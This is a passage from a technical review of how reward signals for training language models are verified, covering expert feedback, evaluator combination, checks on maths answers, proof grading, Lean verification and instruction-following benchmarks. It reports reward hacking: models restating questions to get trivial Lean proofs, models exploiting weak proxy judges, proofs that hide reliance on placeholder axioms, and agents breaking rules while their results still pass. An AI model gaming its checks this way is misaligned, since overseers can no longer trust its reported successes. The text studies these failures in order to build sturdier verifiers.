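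Larger developers' reports from 2026 describe similar arrangements with more kinds of evaluator. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes rule-based checks for logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. In an internal test, the model-based verifiers beat a standard answer-matching program by an average of 2.0%. For open-ended requests, a reward model compares each answer with a fixed reference, but an answer with fabricated citations or overconfident claims gets zero. For research reports, a model judge marks each rubric criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. StepFun found that the middle grade often didn't match experts' preferences, so it converts the three grades to pass or fail.

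NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single training stage that covers tasks including terminal use, office work, search, mathematics, safety and chat. *Nemotron 3 Super* lists an environment for formal proof verification. DeepSeek separates types of task further. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, it trains a specialist model for each domain, with its own prompts and rewards, then trains one general model to imitate the specialists. This replaced the stage in which its previous model learned from mixed rewards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish too little to show how far they do the same.

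A task's class is a rough guide to which evaluators are competent to check it. It works well when one evaluator can check everything that matters in the class, as with puzzles. But a class like "legal drafting" would send a flawed tax clause and an ambiguous sentence to the same evaluators, though different lawyers would catch them.

### What an expert's time is worth

If experts are expensive, a developer should first ask how many cheaper judgements would match the accuracy of one expert judgement. When lay raters are right 60% of the time and err independently, a majority vote needs about 40 of them to match one expert who is right 90% of the time. At the £0.60 per pair that Hosking and colleagues paid crowd workers, 40 judgements cost £24, so an expert who needs ten minutes per pair is cheaper at any rate below £144 an hour.

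The comparison reverses on easier tasks. If three independent lay raters are each right 85% of the time, their majority vote is right 94% of the time, which beats the expert and costs £1.80. Experts are therefore most useful where lay judgements are close to chance or systematically wrong, and their time is largely wasted on pairs like the two replies to the professor.

Experts can write the test instead of judging each answer, so that they work once per task, however many answers the model writes. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained five versions of NVIDIA's model, each on a different set of expert-written tasks. Hidden tests graded the software tasks. For instruction following, office tools, charts and documents, a model judge applied the experts' rubrics or reference answers. Scores rose on all twelve main benchmarks, by 4.5 to 13.8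 points, although the uncertainty range for the gain on one coding benchmark includes zero. Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which sells such data and built four of the benchmarks, but their programming results on other groups' benchmarks rely on hidden tests rather than on Surge's judgement.

Experts can't always anticipate what a model will get wrong, which is a reason to save some of their time for later. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, propose to train against a cheap proxy until it stops working, and only then to collect the expert's written comments. In outline:

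1. A weak model judge, the proxy, scores the answers, and the language model trains on its scores.
2. After every 50 training steps, an expert scores about 100 answers to check whether their quality has fallen.
3. If the expert's scores have dropped significantly, training stops. The expert writes detailed feedback on new answers.
4. The developer uses this feedback to improve the proxy, and training resumes.

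Ye and Benton tried this on short stories by Qwen3 8B and research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. They compared each method's improvement with the improvement from having the expert score every answer in training. The table gives the share of that improvement each method achieved and how many times fewer expert judgements it needed.

| Use of expert feedback | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
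| None, except to decide when to stop | 8% | 39% |
| Revising the proxy's rubric | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Retraining the proxy | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer; or 100%, 3 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |

For the stories, the rubric method used about 3,000 expert judgements, which implies that direct scoring would need roughly 150,000. If each judgement takes ten minutes and an expert's time costs £100 an hour, the rubric method costs £50,000 and direct scoring £2.5 million. Retraining that cut the number of judgements for direct scoring twentyfold would bring its cost down to about £125,000, and it would recover more than twice as much of the improvement as the rubric method.

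The successful version didn't follow the proposal's slogan, though. To retrain the proxy, Ye and Benton collected feedback at fixed intervals of several hundred steps instead of waiting for a failure. The version that did wait used most of its expert judgements for detecting failures and choosing between proxies rather than for teaching. For research plans, its revised rubrics did no better than the original proxy. Waiting is also risky because Ye and Benton found the damage difficult to undo once the model had learned to exploit the proxy.

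A proxy that learned only from the expert's numerical scores failed within 200 steps every time, while one that learned only from the expert's written comments did as well as one that had both. When the feedback went into the proxy's prompt, choosing the most uncertain or most disputed answers for comment was no better than choosing at random. This is a reason to be cautious about using disagreement, an obvious signal, to decide when to call an expert.

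The "expert" in these experiments was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, which can write thousands of long critiques in a consistent format without tiring. Human experts might give better feedback on each answer but much less of it. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice on two tasks, so the savings are promising but far from certain.

### A request that crosses classes

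Suppose a company asks for a supply contract of at most five pages, with a price that follows a steel index. A program can count the pages, and a financial analyst can test the price formula by calculating the price at several index values. Judging whether the clauses protect the company requires a commercial lawyer. If a pipeline classifies the request as instruction following, it checks little besides the page count. If it classifies the request as legal drafting, the lawyer may approve the price formula without testing it.

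The developer could split the judgement into parts, and there is some evidence that this works when the parts are easy to separate. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on a rubric score from a model judge, then added code checks for features such as sentence length and semicolons. The checks brought these features closer to human writing, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that combining verifiable and rubric rewards beat using either alone. But that research used verifiable rewards for some questions and rubrics for others, so it is weaker evidence about a single request that needs both.

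Splitting requires a rule for putting the parts back together. With a plain average, a contract that meets the page limit and satisfies the lawyer but has the wrong formula scores 0.67. Mehta and Chen use a stricter rule for some of their tasks:

reward = (c + 0.5a) / 1.5

Here c is the share of criteria met, and a is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. The same contract scores 0.44, and a contract that meets every criterion scores 1. A developer who considers a wrong price unacceptable could set the reward to zero for any contract that contains one, as StepFun does for fabricated citations.

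Even a strict rule can't detect an error in how the parts of a contract fit together, so someone has to read the whole contract. For example, the formula might use the index on the delivery date while the definitions clause refers to the order date. An analyst who reads only the formula and a lawyer who reads only the clauses would both approve. The page limit causes a similar problem, because the easiest way to save half a page may be to drop the liability cap.

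Several evaluators could each do that, but the result depends on how many objections it takes to reject a contract. In a hypothetical case, three people each wrongly object to 10% of sound contracts, and only one of them can recognise a particular defect, which that person misses 10% of the time. They judge independently, and the other two object to the defective contract 10% of the time, as they would to a sound one.

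| Rule | Defective contracts accepted | Sound contracts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Two objections needed | 83% | 3% |
| One objection is enough | 8% | 27% |

The second rule rejects far more sound contracts, but that is probably the better mistake to make in training, because systematic misses did much more damage in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. False alarms would also be less common if each evaluator could object only to matters within their competence, including how those matters fit with the rest of the contract.

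If no lawyer is available, the developer can leave the whole request out of training, though the model then learns nothing from it. This is safer than withholding feedback on only the legal part while still rewarding the page count and the formula. The parts compete for space, so partial feedback would reward the model for cutting clauses that nobody is checking.

A model's behaviour on a task can change even when that task is left out of training. The version that Mehta and Chen trained only on questions about documents also completed 8.0 percentage points more tasks than the original model on AutomationBench, a test of office automation. But it broke at least one rule in 40.0% of the tasks, up from 34.7%. The version trained on office tools, which lost reward for making prohibited changes, broke rules in 32.5% of tasks, down from 37.3%. A developer who leaves contracts out of training should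 therefore still have a lawyer check a sample of the model's work on contracts afterwards.

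## Mathematics: answer checking, proof grading and formal verification

A single evaluator can come closer to checking everything in a piece of mathematics than in a supply contract, which no one evaluator can check completely. A developer can compare a model's final answer with a known one, have someone grade the written argument, or require a proof that a computer can check step by step. The stricter checks detect more errors, but they need more preparation and can fail in ways that are harder to notice.

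### Matching final answers

Comparing answers is trivial for whole numbers but harder when one correct answer can be written in many forms. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, give the example of a reference answer written as (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞). A model that answers "all real numbers except −4" is right, although the two expressions share almost no symbols.

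The traditional tool for checking answers is a rule-based matcher, which converts both answers into algebraic expressions and tests whether they are equal. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) examined a popular one, math-verify, in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. Math-verify failed to match −4ni with −4in because the symbols were in a different order and the i was formatted differently. It also failed to match two infinite products that were identical except that one used n as its counter and the other used m.

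A model judge can make the comparison instead. To see which method is more reliable, Aggarwal and colleagues sampled cases where math-verify and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference, 100 that only math-verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted. Two people judged each case, and o3 was right in 94% of the 168 cases on which they agreed.

The sample contains only cases where the two methods disagreed, so the 6% doesn't measure math-verify's ordinary accuracy, and any mistake that both methods made is absent. But the results do show that math-verify can be too lenient as well as too strict. Its published precision and recall imply that it rejected 70 of the 75 right answers in the set and accepted 88 of the 93 wrong ones.

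Aggarwal and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with different verifiers. One training set had mostly numerical answers, and the other required equations, matrices, sets and other complex expressions. The last two columns show the average score across mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Verifier | Agreement with people on the 168 cases | Trained on mostly numerical answers | Trained on complex answers |
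|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| math-verify | 6% | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier, a small model trained for matching | 83% | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model | 95% | 30.5 | 31.8 |

Any of the verifiers works for numerical answers, but the choice matters enormously for complex ones, where training with general-verifier left the model worse than it started. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can badly damage training. That seems too general, because Plesner and colleagues found that random errors at a similar rate did little harm. More likely, general-verifier's mistakes follow a pattern that the model could exploit. The agreement rate is again a poor guide to a verifier's effect on training, since math-verify did far worse than general-verifier on the disputed cases but did less damage in training.

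GPT-OSS-120B also had an advantage because it had supplied the reference answers. The complex problems were synthetic and had no known solutions, so the researchers had GPT-OSS-120B attempt each one eight times and kept an answer if at least five attempts agreed. If the model made the same mistake five times, that mistake would become the reference answer, and training would penalise the right one. This can't have happened too often, since the trained model also improved on benchmarks with independently sourced answers.

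Checking answers to competition problems against trusted reference answers is close to solved. Luong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro do this for 800 answers and compared its verdicts with human ones. It accepted one of 275 wrong answers (a miss rate of 0.4%) and rejected eight of 525 right ones (a false alarm rate of 1.5%).

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even a perfect matcher checks only the final answer, not how the model reached it. A model that simplified 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes would earn the full reward in training, because the answer is correct even though the method is invalid.

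Multiple-choice questions make such shortcuts easier. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, o3's score fell from 69% to 57%, and that of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, from 69% to 54%. Some of the drop is expected, because picking an answer is easier than producing one. But in one case they examined closely, Qwen3 had used the options to work backwards to the right choice. Without them, it made false assumptions and got the problem wrong.

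Luong and colleagues built separate tests of answers and proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The first has 400 problems with short answers, and the second has 60 problems that require full proofs, which human experts graded. The table shows some results from 2025. Its proof scores come from the harder half of the proof problems.

| Model | Short answers | Proofs |
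|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 68% | 11% |
| Grok 4 | 73% | 19% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO version) | 80% | 66% |

Current models are much stronger. The two tests use different problems, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure the share of right answers that came from bad reasoning. The differences between models are more informative. Grok 4 was only seven points behind Gemini Deep Think on answers but 47 points behind on proofs, so a developer who looked only at final answers would have thought the two models were close.

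### Grading proofs in ordinary language

An evaluator has to read the reasoning to detect faults in it. Human experts are still the standard for this, but they are slow and expensive, so several groups have tested whether models can grade proofs on the International Mathematical Olympiad's 0-to-7 scale.

Luong and colleagues built a grader called ProofAutoGrader by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the proof to grade, a reference solution and grading guidelines. Across 14 public models, the correlation between its average marks and those of human experts was 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

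Those numbers are weaker evidence of accuracy on individual proofs than they seem, because each one compares averages over 30 problems. If a grader's mark for a single proof is typically off by two points in a random direction, the average of 30 such marks is typically off by 2/√30, or about 0.4 points. A grader can therefore rank models well while being unreliable on any particular proof.

IMO-GradingBench, from the same researchers, tests how accurately models mark individual proofs. It contains 1,000 model-written proofs graded by experts, with roughly equal numbers in four categories: correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect. The model doing the grading sees only the problem and the proof. o3 did best at categorizing, putting 54% of the proofs in the right category, compared with about 25% for guessing. Gemini Deep Think's marks were closest to the experts', with an average error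 of 1.3 points, or 18.4% of the scale. Part of that error was unavoidable because the models could give only four different marks, so even a perfect grader would have been off by 3.9%.

Training rewards proofs one at a time, so accuracy on individual proofs matters more for training than the correlation of averages. Luong and colleagues also found signs that ProofAutoGrader makes systematic errors, which do more damage in training than random ones. It sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down correct proofs because they were unconventional.

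### Proofs with planted errors

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) tested model graders on errors whose place and severity the researchers controlled. The researchers started with correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). They planted errors that should lower the grade by a chosen number of marks, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, and produced 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs.

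Two human experts' marks agreed with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. The experts gave exactly the same mark to 58% of the proofs and were within one point on 85%.

None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70, even with a reference solution, a marking scheme and a majority vote over 16 attempts. Without the reference solution and the marking scheme, the best model scored 0.53.

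Ospanov and colleagues propose a different procedure, MABGrader, in which the model first writes a defence of every mark from 0 to 7. It then rates how fair the defences are, one at a time. An algorithm chooses which defence to rate next, favouring marks that have scored well so far and marks whose defences have rarely been rated. The table compares MABGrader with a majority vote using the prompt from an earlier system, ProofGrader. Both methods had the reference solution and the marking scheme. "Bias" is the average number of marks by which the grader's mark exceeded the experts' mark.

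| Model | Majority vote: agreement | Majority vote: bias | MABGrader: agreement | MABGrader: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | −0.7 | 0.66 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.46 | +1.3 | 0.63 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | +1.9 | 0.57 | −1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | +2.2 | 0.35 | +0.2 |

Under the majority vote, three of the four models gave marks that were too high, by 1.3 to 2.2 on average. Sixteen votes don't help much if the model misses the same gap each time. Making the model argue for low marks as well as high ones removed most of this excess, though Qwen's marks then became too low.

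The test used 48 proofs of six problems, so small differences between models mean little. The task was also easier than ordinary grading in one respect, because the researchers made each flawed proof by altering the reference solution, and a grader that had the reference could look for the differences. A grader can't find errors this way when a flawed proof takes a different approach from the reference.

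Planting errors by hand is slow, so Ospanov and colleagues also automated it. Their pipeline, TROJAN, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a correct solution, a marking scheme and a target mark. The model plants suitable errors, criticises the result and revises it until it accepts the proof twice in a row. Experts who graded 50 of these proofs came within one point of the intended mark 83% of the time.

Graders found the synthetic errors slightly easier than the human ones, but fine-tuning on the proofs still raised Qwen3.5-27B's agreement on similar proofs from 0.36 to 0.47 when it had the reference solution. Without the reference, agreement rose from −0.11 to only 0.06, barely better than chance. The training seems to have taught the model to compare a proof with a good one more carefully, but not how to judge a proof by itself.

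### When a reference solution is enough

If graders' accuracy depends largely on having a reference solution, a cheaper grader may be accurate enough when given one. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested this on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. Every grader received a reference solution and had to decide only whether the proof should pass, which meant at least 6 marks out of 7.

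| Grader | Agreement with experts | Cost of 200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | $28.61 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.5% | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | $0.00 |

The two best cheap models did as well as the expensive ones, within a margin of five points. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first partly by luck, because it averaged 85.1% over four runs, but the conclusion still holds with that average. Grayzel contrasts this result with a study by Naik and colleagues in which graders had no reference solution and cheap models were about 10% less accurate than the best ones.

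A reference solution can only partly make up for a grader's lack of ability. The expensive models were still better at ranking proofs by quality, so the result applies to pass/fail grading and not to finer differences in quality. Some models are too weak to benefit from a reference. Ospanov and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed with experts more without one, because they often couldn't follow the solution and made things up.

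Grayzel also combined the verdicts of the three cheap models on all 1,000 proofs. The published figures imply these error rates:

| Rule for passing a proof | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three graders pass it | 16% | 9% |
| All three graders pass it | 7% | 22% |

The stricter rule looks better for training, because false alarms did less damage than misses in experiments by Egashira and colleagues. But experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that the rule passed.

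That share depends heavily on how many of the proofs are sound. About a third of the proofs in the benchmark deserved to pass. Suppose the problems are so hard that only 5% of a model's proofs are sound, and the error rates stay the same. The strict rule would pass 78% of the sound proofs (3.9% of all proofs) and 7% of the flawed ones (6.5% of all proofs), so more than 60% of the rewarded proofs would be wrong. Graders with this accuracy are therefore useful when a model can already solve a fair share of the problems, but much riskier on problems at the edge of its ability.

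A reference solution also exists only for problems that someone has solved. For a new theorem, a developer needs either a grader that can judge the argument without a reference solution or a different kind of proof.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements together with their proofs. The solution of a quadratic equation, for example, could begin with this statement:

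`theorem solutions (x : ℝ) : x^2 - 5*x + 6 = 0 ↔ x = 2 ∨ x = 3`

In words, a real number x satisfies the equation if and only if it is 2 or 3. The proof is usually a sequence of tactics, which are instructions that break the current goal into simpler ones. One tactic might rewrite the equation as (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0. Another might use the fact that a product is zero only if one of its factors is. The remaining tactics would substitute 2 and 3 into the equation to show that both work.

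Lean expands these tactics into a complete formal argument, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from Lean's rules. If the author forgets to show that 3 is a solution, part of the goal remains open and Lean rejects the proof. Unless the software has a bug, Lean misses no errors in the argument, however polished the writing is.

Lean raises false alarms when it rejects good ideas because of small mistakes in the code. Training systems cause more false alarms by setting a time limit. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) tested limits between 5 and 30 seconds per proof. Five seconds gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer. Fifteen seconds gave the best overall balance, possibly because that limit favoured short proofs.

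### Turning the verdict into a reward

The simplest reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. In the training method that Kim and Yun use, the model makes several attempts at the same theorem, and each attempt's reward is compared with the average:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight fail, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from that theorem.

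Lean can provide more detail than this, because it reports where a proof first goes wrong. Kim and Yun use the report to score each tactic:

- Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1.
- In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05.
- The tactic with the first error and everything after it score −0.1.

Later tactics get the lower score even if Lean reports no errors in them, because they build on a failed step. The method then subtracts the mean reward for the theorem and adds the result to the ordinary advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token names the tactic and so largely determines what the proof does next.

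When all eight attempts fail, the mean is zero, so valid tactics still get −0.05 and faulty ones −0.1. Training therefore discourages faulty tactics more than valid ones, whereas the simple reward gave no information in this case. Because valid tactics in a failed proof score slightly below zero, a model gains nothing by padding the proof with valid but irrelevant ones.

The improvements were modest. With 64 attempts per problem, the 7-billion-parameter model STP-Lean solved 56.7% of the problems in the MiniF2F benchmark before this training, 57.9% after training with the simple reward, and 59.2% after training with both rewards. On ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics, it stayed at about 19%. A second model, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, gained less than a percentage point on each benchmark, which is close to the variation between runs. Step-level rewards help the model learn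 from a reliable check without making the check stricter.

### Proving the wrong statement

Lean's kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement captures what the user wanted to know. Suppose a user asks for the solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, and the system leaves a blank in the formal statement for the answer. A model could fill the blank with "the set of x such that x² − 5x + 6 = 0". The statement to prove is then that the set of solutions equals itself. Lean accepts the proof immediately, but the user still hasn't been told that the solutions are 2 and 3.

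Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, describe the same trick of restating the question as the answer for x² = 4, and note that it leads to reward hacking in training. One defence is to compare the answer with a trusted reference. They instead restrict the answer's form. The model may propose a new answer only when the candidates it received are all whole numbers or finite decimals, and the new answer must be a number of the same kind, which can't restate the question.

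The formal statement can also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match the original problem. Language models now write most of the formalisations in large training sets. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, children share 12 sweets and get four each, and the task is to find the number of children. The formal version required only that the answer divide 12, so 6 was provable as well as the correct answer, 3.

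If a problem has exactly one answer and Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. Lin and colleagues trained a prover to look for such cases by doubling its reward when one proof worked for two answers. They tested statements from three open-weight formalisers. Lean accepted a proof for 46% of the statements, and the test exposed 5.4% of all statements as unfaithful, so at least one in nine of those with an accepted proof was wrong. The test exposed 1.8% of the statements from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model.

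These are minimum figures, because a wrong statement may have only one provable answer, or the prover may fail to find the second. But the test caught errors that careful reading missed. When Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra judged 225 statements that the test had exposed as wrong, both rated 17 as faithful. When told that two answers were provable, both changed their verdict on all 17.

### Translations that repair mistakes

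Formal verification could also help check a proof written in ordinary language, if a formaliser translated each step and a prover tested it. The translation would have to preserve any mistakes. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does. A language model slightly altered each of 12,784 reasoning steps, taken from solutions that people had marked as correct, to make it false. Eight systems formalised both versions, and a prover tried to prove or refute the results. If a false step becomes a provable statement, the formaliser has silently corrected the mistake.

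In one example, the altered step assumed that 3ˣ = 5 and then drew a false conclusion. The formaliser declared x to be a natural number, although it had treated x as a real number in the original, correct step. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false conclusion became provable.

All four specialised formalisers often made such silent corrections. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, also made the most on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the corrections are a side effect of training formalisers to produce provable statements. The four general-purpose models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made them much less often. Nearly all the altered steps were in fact false (three model judges put the share at 97.8%, and a human check supported it), so a flawed test doesn't explain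 these results.

This can easily happen with the circular proof about averages. A student assumes that (a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab), rearranges it to (√a − √b)² ≥ 0 and stops, since a square is never negative. But every step is reversible, so a formaliser that reverses their order will produce a valid proof. Lean will accept that proof, and the student's flawed one will receive a full reward.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, try to prevent this with a system that finds the first error in an ordinary proof. It divides the proof into small steps, picks out the suspicious ones and states exactly what each must establish. This matters because a strong prover could otherwise get from the first line to the last by a route of its own and never touch the faulty step. The system then translates the claim into Lean and scores the translation between 0 and 1:

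faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × overall fidelity

A translation that keeps the conclusion (1.0) but only half of the premises (0.5), and has an overall fidelity of 0.9, scores 0.64. The system sends low-scoring translations back for revision and counts Lean's result as evidence only when the translation is faithful.

On 350 olympiad-level proofs, FaithSieve identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 81.4% of cases. GPT-5.4, the model it is built on, scored 72.3% when it judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. Some of the improvement probably comes from the finer division into steps rather than from Lean. A language model also scores the faithfulness of the translations, so translation errors that it can't recognise will go undetected.

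### What people still have to check

Developers can close some of the remaining gaps with fixed rules. The first is to lock the statement before the prover starts and reject any proof of a different statement. One of the provers that Lin and colleagues tested changed the supplied statement so often that it produced acceptable proofs for only 8.1% of the statements, even when the right answer was always among its candidates.

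The second rule is to check a proof's axioms, the assumptions it uses without proving them. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets unfinished work compile by assuming whatever is missing. Searching the text for `sorry` isn't enough, because Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found proofs that passed such a search and compiled but still depended on the placeholder's axiom. It is safer to have Lean list every axiom behind the theorem and to accept only the three standard ones that ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on.

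The checks left to people take about as long for an enormous formal proof as for a short one. Suppose a system proves a famous conjecture in five million lines of Lean. A referee who read 1,000 lines a day would need 5,000 working days, or about 20 years, but Lean's kernel does all of that checking instead. People still have to read the theorem's statement, the list of axioms, and every definition the statement depends on, except those in a library that others have already examined. They can also guard against bugs in the kernel by running the proof through a second, independently written one.

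Checking that the formal statement matches the intended one is manageable for a famous conjecture, because the statement is short and many mathematicians know exactly what it should say. The risk lies in any new definitions. If the conjecture says that all objects of some kind have a certain property, and a mistake in the definition means that no such objects exist, the theorem is vacuously true. An expert could find that mistake in an afternoon without reading any of the proof's five million lines. The expert would still have to read some of them to learn why the conjecture is true, since Lean doesn't check whether people can follow the argument.

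Training, by contrast, involves short proofs of a huge number of statements. Aggarwal and colleagues built a set of 248,748 complex problems. If each had a formal translation and an expert spent ten minutes comparing it with the original, this would take more than 41,000 hours, or over 20 years for one person working full time. Developers therefore have to leave most of the comparison to automated tests and have experts check a sample. The kernel will still reject every faulty proof, so the reward will be about as reliable as the translations.

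## Explicit instructions graded apart from overall preference

A program can check an announcement's word count as reliably as Lean can check a proof, but the word count is a much smaller part of what the user wanted. Most requests combine requirements that a program can check with qualities that only a reader can judge. If an evaluator gives one overall rating, an answer's pleasing qualities can offset a broken instruction, much as an assertive tone led crowd workers to overlook factual errors.

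Suppose a bakery asks for an announcement of its opening and states three constraints: at most 80 words, the date "3 May", and no exclamation marks. Answer A is charming but ends with an exclamation mark. Answer B is plain and meets all three constraints. Answer C, which is just "3 May", also meets all three but is useless as an announcement. Readers' overall preference scores for the three answers are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2.

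| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A |
| Share of constraints met | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | B and C tie |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.60 | B |
| Sum with 60% on preference | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.52 | A |
| All constraints first, then preference | third | first | second | B |

Readers who grade on overall preference reward charm, and they penalize A for the exclamation mark only if they notice it and mind. Grading only the constraints doesn't reward the model for writing B rather than C, which is much easier to write.

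A weighted sum lets a higher preference score offset a missed constraint. If the weight on preference is w, A beats B when 0.3w is greater than (1 − w)/3, which happens once w passes about 53%. The more constraints there are, the less missing one lowers the total. If the bakery had stated ten and A had missed one, the equal-weight sum would be 0.90 for A and 0.80 for B, so A would win.

If meeting all the constraints comes first, B wins at any weight, but C also ranks above A. That seems wrong here, because the bakery could delete an exclamation mark in a second. Ranking C above A would make more sense if A ran to 95 words and the bakery had bought a printed space that holds 80.

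### Violations that a single grade conceals

Reward models, the usual source of overall scores, are poor at detecting broken rules. *CompliBench* (2026) tested several on conversations in which a healthcare, insurance or airline chatbot had to follow set guidelines. The best one missed about 50% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 40% of the compliant turns. By the formula for an evaluator who breaks ties at random, it would pick a compliant answer over a violating one only 55% of the time. These reward models were trained on preferences about single exchanges, not long conversations, so they would probably do better on the bakery's announcement.

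Checking only the outcome of a task can also miss broken instructions. *MultiVerse* (2026) tests agents that carry out tasks with software tools, and separately grades the final state, the final response and whether the agent followed the user's instructions. In 30.6% of failed attempts, the agent passed every check on the state and the response but broke an instruction, so a grader that looked only at results would have counted the attempt as a success. Agents most often broke instructions about what to say and how to format it, when to ask for clarification, and which procedures to follow.

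### Which constraints a program can check

Developers usually call a constraint "hard" if simple code can check it, as with length, keywords and format, and "soft" if checking it takes judgement, as with tone and content. "Write with a funny tone" is an explicit instruction, but readers can reasonably disagree about whether an answer follows it.

Some constraints that look clear-cut have ambiguous cases. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, a simple text comparison fails because of the formatting marks, though most people would say the model had followed the instruction.

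It can also be unclear whether a soft constraint has been violated. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), a model judge made 9,393 checks of whether proposals kept to their constraints. It found 470 constraints unmet, but classified 450 of them as "stretched" and only 20 as "violated". When people labelled proposals, they classified 59 of 106 unmet constraints as violated. A pass/fail reward has to count stretched constraints as either passes or failures. With this judge, the failure rate would be 0.2% if they passed and 5% if they failed.

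IFEval, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues that made this kind of grading popular, avoids soft constraints. Its 541 prompts use 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a forbidden keyword or a reply entirely in capitals. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions, but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts.

IFEval also has a loose score, which addresses the bold postscript problem. The program removes formatting marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and accepts the answer if any version passes. This raised GPT-4's score on whole prompts to 79.3%. Loose scoring reduces false alarms but allows more misses, since an answer that exceeds a word limit can pass once the program removes its first line.

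### Learning the test's constraints

By 2025, models with only 2 billion parameters scored over 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 types of constraint rather than how to follow instructions. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, and found that strong models of the time, including Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

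That drop is weak evidence of overfitting on its own, because Pyatkin and colleagues also chose difficult constraints, such as requiring two statements for every question in the answer. Their training experiments are more convincing. Models trained on one range of values, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, did consistently worse on a different range, such as 1 to 20, than models trained on that second range. Models trained on a wider range that included the tested one did at least as well as those trained on the tested range alone.

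In a similar comparison in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote a separate check for each constraint and counted an answer as good only if it passed every check. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to prefer good answers to bad ones, using prompts developed from 433 IFEval prompts. Its score on the remaining IFEval prompts rose from 71.2% to 90.7%, but its IFBench score rose only from 26.5% to 32.0%.

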